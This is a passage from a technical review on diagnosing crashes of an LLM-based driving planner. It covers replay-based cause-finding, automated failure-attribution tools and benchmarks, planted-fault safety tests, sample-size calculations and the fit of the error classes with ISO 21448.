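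Repairing one fault can cause a crash because faults sometimes cancel out. Suppose a planner overlooks a car on its left and chooses LANE_LEFT, but the parser turns this into IDLE. The planner's vehicle stays in its lane and doesn't crash. If someone fixes the parser, the same choice steers the vehicle into the other car.

### How far back should the search for a cause go?

In eight of Jev-AD's 12 remaining merge collisions, a car on the ramp was trapped near the ramp's end. Every available action had been labelled dangerous for several decisions in a row. Only one of the 12 collisions followed a choice that broke the instruction to avoid dangerous actions.

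If a replay started at the last decision before one of these eight crashes, probably no repair would prevent the crash, and the test would classify it as unavoidable, even though the car could have avoided it earlier. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop. If the ramp ends in 25 metres and the next lane is full, the car will crash whatever the planner does. One second earlier, it had 45 metres and could have stopped.

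Whether a collision is unavoidable therefore depends on the starting point and on which actions the car has. No setting would have prevented two of the 12 accident types that Feng and colleagues studied. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or from behind, which most driving software cannot avoid. In the other, the car had no feasible route to its destination and wandered off the road.

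Better decisions earlier may have prevented some of those eight Jev-AD collisions. More accurate predictions hardly helped, since the version with a copy of the simulator still had ten merge collisions. GPT-6-luna, which received the same foresight as Jev, had only three, and it drove more slowly than Jev when told to hurry (22.9 m/s on average, against 26.7). This suggests that the cause was an early choice, perhaps to approach too fast. The evidence is thin, because nine of Jev-AD's 12 collisions came from three of the 50 scenes. On the freeway, by contrast, replacing the trained model with the simulator copy removed all 14 remaining collisions. Those look like model errors, since only the predictions changed.

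*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a study of failures in other language-model agents, defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. This definition works for an agent that answers a question in a few dozen steps, but in driving it would tend to select decisions made long before the crash, because almost any early change in speed puts the car in a different place later and may avoid the collision by luck.

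A better rule for driving might be to rewind from the crash one decision at a time and stop at the latest point where some repair prevents the collision in most repeats. The repair that works there determines the label. In the ramp example, it would be braking one second before the car became trapped. The rule favours last-second rescues over good planning, so it would be sensible to also report the result at a fixed interval before impact, such as 5 seconds.

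### Automated methods

Replaying every collision in eight ways takes a lot of effort, and several groups have built tools that look for causes with less. They differ mainly in whether they change something and rerun the scene or only read the record.

ROCAS, a system by Feng and colleagues, reruns the collision. It first changes the surroundings, for example by removing a vehicle, until it finds a small change that prevents the collision. It then compares the messages that the software's modules exchanged in the runs with and without the collision, and picks out the module whose messages diverged first. Finally, it searches that module's settings for a small change that also prevents the collision. Narrowing the search matters because the driving software Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all of them found nothing within 12 hours. The approach needs a planner with separate modules,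 so it should suit one with distinct stages, like C-TRAIL, but it can't find the faulty part of a program that goes straight from camera images to steering.

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses recordings without rerunning them. The software cuts out the parts unrelated to the accident, which in one example reduced 17 seconds to four. It then checks, in order, the car's predictions against what other vehicles did, the high-level decision, the planned speed, and whether the car followed its plan. An accident with both a bad prediction and a bad decision will therefore tend to count as a prediction fault.

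In 103 accidents, the software found 264 causes, or about 2.6 per accident. One of the five kinds of cause, loss of control, appeared in all 103 because every accident happened in simulated rain or snow. A cause present in every accident doesn't help explain why one run crashed and another didn't. Sun and colleagues also tested the software on 1,206 accidents from versions of Apollo with a known, planted fault. In this test, they treated the cause that lasted much longer than the others as the main one. Most of the mistakes were in accidents with several closely related causes.

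*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives its categories from observed failures instead of using three classes chosen in advance. Experts described the causes of a sample of failures in their own words, a language model extracted keywords, and a clustering algorithm grouped them. A model that takes images and text as input then assigns each new failure to one or more groups, since a failure can have several causes. But the groups are only as good as the experts' diagnoses. Training on new data generated from the results corrected 62.5% of the failures on a public set of driving recordings. This suggests the labels were useful, although extra training data might have helped even if some labels were wrong.

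The easiest approach is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works, using 184 failures of systems in which several language-model agents work together on a task. The table lists the first results on Who&When alongside those of the two tools for driving accidents.

| Source | Test | Task | Result |
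|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 144 simulated accidents | Find the faulty setting | Worked for 10 of 12 accident types |
| Sun and colleagues | 281 accidents, prediction faults | Identify the fault | 96.4% |
| Sun and colleagues | 925 accidents, planning faults | Identify the fault | 85.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Name the agent at fault | 53.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Name the decisive step | 14.2% |

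*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised these last two figures to 72.3% and 52.7%. Its method maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then follows the error back along those links. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models were not consistently better when simply asked for the faulty step.

Deng and colleagues also used 300 failures from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, and found the right step in 80.3% of cases but the right kind of error in only 41.0%. The lower figure is more relevant here because sorting crashes into policy, model and mapping errors means identifying the kind of error. It doesn't predict accuracy for driving, though, since the benchmark has 18 kinds of error, according to *ReCast* (2026), and three should be easier to tell apart. *VERSE* found the opposite in its tests,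 where reading the record revealed the kind of failure much more reliably than its location.

High scores on Who&When Pro also call for some caution. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that let simple predictors match or beat GPT-4.1 without comparing one step with another. These predictors may be detecting traces of how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors.

The human labels behind these benchmarks are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 84 hours labeling the 184 failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts first worked separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step. C-TRAIL's labels may be no easier to assign.

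Because a simulator can replay crashes, a language model could label only the ones it is confident about and leave the rest for replay. In *VERSE*'s tests, 45% of the labels had a confidence above 0.85, and 95% of those were correct. If a model did equally well on driving crashes, it would roughly halve the number of replays. A random sample of its confident labels would still need checking, because confidence scores that are reliable on one kind of task may not be reliable on another.

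## How can the breakdown guide safety testing?

Replaying a crash can reveal its cause. Engineers can also plant a known fault in a planner and see whether it crashes. Separating policy, model and mapping errors helps engineers design these tests, because each class calls for a different fault and a different record of what happened.

There is some evidence that diagnosing failures before trying to fix them helps. Ma and colleagues retrained a camera-based driving program using several kinds of extra data. Generated scenes that did not target any particular failure left its collision rate unchanged at 0.31%, while generated scenes that matched the diagnosed causes lowered it to 0.19%. This support is modest because the rates are very small and come from checking planned paths against recorded traffic.

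### A test for each class

| | Policy error | Model error | Mapping error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log at every decision | Votes, prior, and each action's visits and average score | True and assumed position of each nearby vehicle, and whether it passed the filter | Chosen action, command sent, target lane and speed before and after |
| Fault to plant | Conflicting votes, or unanimous votes for a dangerous action | A missing, misplaced or wrongly predicted vehicle | A different command, after the planner has chosen |
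| Scenario | Highway, closing on a slower car with both neighbouring lanes full | Roundabout | Intersection, and the outer lanes of the highway |
| Pass criterion | The planner still brakes | No more collisions than a reference planner with the same information | Software detects every mismatch before the next decision |

For a policy test, suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s, 15 metres behind a car doing 20 m/s. With SLOWER, the gap would shrink by only about 3 metres, while one second of FASTER would probably lead to a collision. The tester supplies the five replies instead of calling the language model, keeping every relation correct and varying the votes from five for SLOWER to five for FASTER.

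A test like this takes about 23 minutes for 300 decisions, since each C-TRAIL decision takes about 4.6 seconds without calls to the language model. If the planner never accelerates in 300 tries, it probably accelerates less than 1% of the time for that scene and that split of votes. The test should include the unanimous case, even though Cui and colleagues' definition of a policy error excludes it.

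The tester has to insert the fault at the right point. If the tester overwrote the search's final choice with FASTER, the executed action would differ from the chosen one, so the test would introduce a mapping error.

Model errors are best tested at a roundabout, because they account for most of the extra failures C-TRAIL has there compared with the highway. The tester might take a car that is about to continue round the ring and drop its relation, put it in the wrong lane, or make the search assume that it will leave at the next exit. If only the relation is missing, the planner still has the car's measured position and should avoid it. If the car is missing from every input, no planner could react to it, and a collision shows only how dangerous the omission is. The pass criterion therefore compares the planner with a reference that has the same information.

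The mapping can be tested exhaustively because the default highway has only 60 combinations of five commands, four lanes and three target speeds. A script can send each command without a language model and compare the new target lane and speed with the expected ones. In 14 of the 60 cases, a lane or speed command should have no effect because the car is already at the edge of the road or the end of its speed range. The planner's software must also recognise these cases. Since ordinary code does the translation, even one undetected mismatch should count as a failure. The tester can then deliberately replace one command with another, such as LANE_LEFT with IDLE, to confirm that the check works.

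### What could happen before trust falls?

In one of two stress tests, set on a highway, Cui and colleagues replaced 40% of the language model's relations with random wrong ones from the fourth step onwards. C-TRAIL's trust score fell from 0.87 to 0.43 by the tenth step. They describe the planner's response as "a self-correcting safety behavior".

Six steps take six seconds, during which a car at 24 m/s travels 144 metres. In the earlier sample scene, the ego vehicle would draw level with vehicle 992 after about two seconds. If trust fell at a steady rate, it would still be above 0.7 then, so a planner that had put 992 in the wrong lane would have had little warning. The ego vehicle could hit vehicle 712, which is braking ahead, after about six seconds. The runs last only ten steps, so trust reached 0.43 just as they ended.

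The paper gives no success or collision rate for this test, so the test shows that the score responds to errors, but not that this change in score prevents crashes. The threshold for triggering C-TRAIL's fallback has no published value, so it is also unclear whether 0.43 is low enough.

Random errors are probably the easiest for C-TRAIL to detect. Suppose all five replies start with the same labels and the tester corrupts each reply separately. The replies then disagree, and by C-TRAIL's formula the average agreement score drops to about 0.36 at the first corrupted step. If the tester instead puts the same wrong label in all five replies, neither the agreement score nor the kinematic check would detect the change. Cui and colleagues do not specify which kind of corruption they used. Trust would not fall gradually in either case unless the software also smooths it over time.

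A more informative version would include both kinds of corruption and report the collisions in each second after the errors begin, alongside those from the same runs without errors.

### Sudden cut-ins

In the other stress test, which involves sudden cut-ins, C-TRAIL and GRAD each lost 8.7 percentage points on the highway and DiLu lost 14.8. These drops are hard to compare because the planners started from such different levels. The table shows the highway results in other ways.

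| | C-TRAIL | DiLu | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100 runs, normal traffic | 11.7 | 26.8 | 68.8 |
| Failures per 100 runs, with cut-ins | 20.4 | 41.6 | 77.5 |
| Increase in failures | 74% | 55% | 13% |
| Share of successes lost | 10% | 20% | 28% |

C-TRAIL looks the least robust when measured by the increase in failures, but the most robust when measured by the share of successes lost. The second measure is fairer because a run that already fails in normal traffic cannot get any worse. C-TRAIL also lost the smallest share of its successes at the roundabout, 12% compared with 23% for DiLu and 33% for GRAD.

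Some of these crashes would have happened with any planner. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead, the gap closes in one second, which may be before the planner's next decision. A better test would run a reference planner through the same cut-ins and count only those in which it avoids a crash.

The cut-in test has no breakdown by error class either. Most of the added failures are presumably model errors, since the planner can locate every car correctly and still fail to predict that one will swerve. But a planner that detects the cut-in and fails to brake has made a policy error, and distinguishing the two requires the logs.

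### Checking the labels

Planted faults can also test the people or programs that label the crashes. The tester starts with runs that end safely, plants one fault in each, and keeps the runs that now crash. The labellers get the records of these crashes without being told about the fault. Sun and colleagues similarly tested their accident-analysis software on versions of Apollo with a known fault.

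Here is an invented result for 100 crashes of each kind:

| Planted fault | Labelled policy | Labelled model | Labelled mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| Model | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Mapping | 10 | 5 | 85 |

These labellers are right in 78% of cases, but their mistakes would make policy errors look too common. They label 30% of model errors as policy errors, perhaps because a bad choice is easier to see in a log than a missing car.

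With a table like this, researchers can correct the published shares. If $P$, $M$ and $G$ are the true shares of policy, model and mapping errors, the share that the labellers call policy errors on the highway is

$$0.85P + 0.30M + 0.10G = 0.523$$

There is a similar equation for each of the other two labels. If C-TRAIL's labellers had made these mistakes, the corrected shares would be:

| | Highway, published | Highway, corrected | Roundabout, published | Roundabout, corrected |
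|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 52.3% | 47.4% | 45.1% | 34.2% |
| Model | 28.6% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 47.3% |
| Mapping | 19.1% | 18.8% | 19.1% | 18.5% |

Policy errors would still be the largest class on the highway, but model errors would be the largest at the roundabout. The real labellers may have been much more accurate than this or made different mistakes. Cui and colleagues do not report checking the labellers' accuracy, so the ranking at the roundabout depends on an unknown error rate.

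The correction assumes that labellers handle planted and natural faults equally well. Planted faults may be easier to spot if they leave traces, such as a car that vanishes from the log for a single step, so copying faults from real logs where possible would be sensible. The sample should also include some crashes with two planted faults and some that the simulator caused, to see whether labellers force them into one of the three classes.

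### How many failures are enough?

Suppose researchers want to know whether policy errors really make up a larger share of failures on the highway (52.3%) than at the roundabout (45.1%). The number of labelled failures they need in each scenario is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The result is about 750 failures per scenario.

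Most runs succeed, so testing requires many more runs than failures. C-TRAIL fails in 11.7% of highway runs and 14.8% of roundabout runs, so it would take roughly 6,400 highway runs and 5,100 roundabout runs to collect enough failures. At about three minutes per run, the tests would take around 580 hours, or 24 days on one machine, and require 575,000 calls to the language model.

C-TRAIL's breakdown may well have come from a sample of this size. If its ±3.1-point interval for policy errors on the highway reflects ordinary sampling variation, the breakdown used at least 1,000 labelled failures. Cui and colleagues collected 100,000 decisions per scenario, which would be 10,000 runs and about 1,170 highway failures. They do not say whether the breakdown used these runs.

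More failures may be needed if some come from nearly identical scenes, because these add less information than independent ones. Labelling mistakes can also raise the number needed by making the difference look smaller. With the invented labellers above, a true shift of 7.2 points from model to policy errors would look like only 4.0 points, and detecting it would take about 2,500 failures per scenario.

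Detecting a change in the overall failure rate takes far fewer runs than detecting one in a single class of error. To detect a drop of a quarter in the overall rate, from 11.7% to 8.8%, researchers need about 1,700 runs of each version of the planner. A small team that wants to know whether an update made its planner safer should therefore compare overall rates first, and use the error classes mainly to find out why the rate changed.

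### Testing a remedy

To test a remedy, researchers should run the planner with the same random seeds before and after the change, so that each pair of runs starts with the same traffic. Suppose a planner crashes in 117 of 1,000 runs before the change and in 90 after it. Treated as two unrelated samples, these results are only borderline evidence that the remedy made a difference (p ≈ 0.05). The evidence is much stronger if the pairs show that 50 seeds led to a crash only before the change and 23 only after it, because a split that uneven would be unlikely if the remedy had no effect (p ≈ 0.002).

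Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same replies from the language model. Testers can store the replies and reuse them until the remedy changes an action, but the scenes then differ and the stored replies no longer apply. Running each seed several times helps to separate the effect of the remedy from random variation in the replies.

Counting only the class that the remedy targets can be misleading. Here are invented results for two remedies aimed at policy errors:

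| Collisions in 1,000 runs | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 60 | 28 | 22 |
| Model | 35 | 41 | 20 |
| Mapping | 22 | 21 | 14 |
| Total | 117 | 90 | 56 |
| Mean speed | 25.0 m/s | 24.8 m/s | 20.4 m/s |

Remedy A prevents more than half of the policy errors, but the total falls by less than a quarter. One reason could be that a car that survives its first bad decision keeps driving and can later crash for another reason. Remedy B looks much better, but the last row shows that the car is crawling, as Gemma3-12B did. A fair test would require the new version to drive about as fast as the old one.

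Speed is not enough if the car fails to complete its task, so tests of a remedy should report how often it does so as a separate figure. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, built a benchmark called interPlan from recordings of real traffic, with added obstacles, vehicles and goals. In 30 of its 80 scenes, the ego vehicle has to change lanes to reach its goal. Two conventional planners had no collisions in these scenes but never reached the goal lane, because they cannot change lanes at all. They still scored 61 and 62 out of 100, since the score also includes comfort and keeping a safe distance.

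### Finding dangerous scenes

Ordinary traffic produces few failures, and many of those are not the planner's fault. Hallgarten and colleagues searched a standard set of recorded scenes and found 51 where a leading planner did badly. In 20 of them, the simulation had started the car in an unsafe position or made an object appear suddenly. In eight more, the other simulated cars behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. Sorting all 51 into policy, model and mapping errors would have mislabelled these 28 scenes, more than half of the total.

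interPlan deliberately uses rare scenes, with ten of each type, including construction sites, accident sites and pedestrians who step into the road. Some of the surrounding cars brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only after it has fully merged. The planner has no advance information about which way a car will react, so these scenes are good for exposing model errors caused by wrong predictions.

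Hallgarten and colleagues also tested a planner in which a language model picks a behaviour once a second, such as merging left or stopping, and a conventional program works out the path. Its best version scored 53 overall, compared with 42 for the best conventional planner. However, it often switched back and forth between overtaking an obstacle and waiting, until it got stuck behind the obstacle. This resembles the indecision that Cui and colleagues call a policy error, but it does not cause a crash, so a test that counts only collisions would miss it. The language models in this test are long out of date, and newer ones may be less indecisive. With ten scenes of each type, one extra failure raises the failure rate for that type by ten percentage points, so interPlan is better for discovering faults than for measuring how common they are.

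Language models can also help make scenes more dangerous. In *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, later retitled *From Words to Collisions*, Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025) started with a safe recorded scene and asked GPT-4o which vehicle would be easiest to turn into a threat. It picked one and suggested reducing the sideways distance to 0.5 metres. After several prompts, they got a modified path for that vehicle that made the scene dangerous. This single example doesn't show how often the method works.

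In their main experiment, on recognising danger, they asked three language models which vehicle a conventional planner's car had hit in each of 100 simulated collisions. With plain coordinates, the models were right less than 25% of the time. Accuracy rose to around 75% with positions relative to the ego vehicle, and to above 90% with distances and times to collision already calculated. Given those calculations, a short program that picks the vehicle with the lowest time to collision might do just as well. Every scene contained a collision, so the experiment does not show how often the models would raise a false alarm.

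A generated crash is useful only if the scene is plausible and a competent planner could have survived it. We learn nothing about the planner by moving a car directly into the ego vehicle's path. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists as future work automated checks of how plausible and dangerous generated scenes are. A simple filter would keep a scene only if a reference planner gets through it safely and the tested planner does not. This would remove scenes that no planner could survive, but it could still keep unrealistic ones.

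### Where the classes fit in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken. The current edition (ISO, 2022) attributes these hazards to functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the system can do. A triggering condition, which is a specific feature of the scene, turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. In the cut-in test, the swerving car is the triggering condition, and the planner's inability to anticipate it is the insufficiency.

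Policy and model errors fit this description well, and the standard explicitly covers insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence. Mapping errors can fall under either ISO 21448 or ISO 26262. A parser that turns "turn left" into IDLE has a software fault, which a separate series of standards, ISO 26262, covers. But if the planner chooses to brake below 20 m/s and the simulator has no command for it, the software is working as designed and the specification is incomplete, which would fall under ISO 21448. A company that followed both standards might therefore send two mapping errors to different teams.

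The standard also defines multiple-point functional insufficiencies, which lead to dangerous behaviour only in combination with insufficiencies in other parts of the system. The C-TRAIL breakdown has no equivalent for crashes with joint causes, because it assigns each failure to only one class.

ISO lists injecting potential triggering conditions as one example of a testing measure. This is closer to C-TRAIL's cut-in test than to its error-injection test, which corrupts the planner's own data. The standard's separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation correspond only loosely to model, policy and mapping errors. C-TRAIL gets exact positions from the simulator, so its model errors arise in planning rather than sensing. Its mapping errors mostly occur before any command reaches the steering or brakes.

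Another clause covers unknown scenarios. Planted faults help little there because testers have to think of the fault first, so they still need long runs in varied traffic to find failures that nobody anticipated.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* applies to series-production vehicles, so a research planner like C-TRAIL does not have to meet it. The standard may also change, since ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026, with the same statement of scope as the first.

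### What highway-env cannot show

A ten-second highway run at 24 m/s covers 240 metres, so C-TRAIL's 11.7 failures per 100 runs amount to about one failure every 2 km. This does not predict the crash rate on a real motorway, because the simulated traffic is dense and some of the failures may not be collisions.

ISO's example of a level of risk that a company might accept is one accident per a certain number of kilometres. Testers can use a simulator to estimate how often close cut-ins end in a collision, but they need data from real traffic to know how often cut-ins occur, because in highway-env the tester decides how many there are. Suppose tests show that 2% of close cut-ins end in a collision. If a car encounters one such cut-in every 500 km, it will have a collision every 25,000 km on average, but if it encounters one every 5,000 km, it will have a collision every 250,000 km.

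The 2% may also be wrong for real roads, where drivers get distracted, misread each other and sometimes make room out of politeness. Highway-env also leaves out the effects of slow decisions and sluggish controls. Cui and colleagues propose testing C-TRAIL next in CARLA and nuPlan, which model a car's motion in more detail, but road tests would still be needed.

The failures would also be harder to sort on a road. A simulator has a perfect record of where every vehicle was, so a tester can check whether the planner's picture of the scene was right. ISO points out that such a complete record is possible only in simulation, because a car perceives real scenes through sensors that miss things and make mistakes. After a real crash, investigators might have only the car's own recordings. If those do not show the other vehicle, it can be difficult to tell whether the sensors missed it or it was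 out of sight, and whether a more careful planner would have slowed down anyway.
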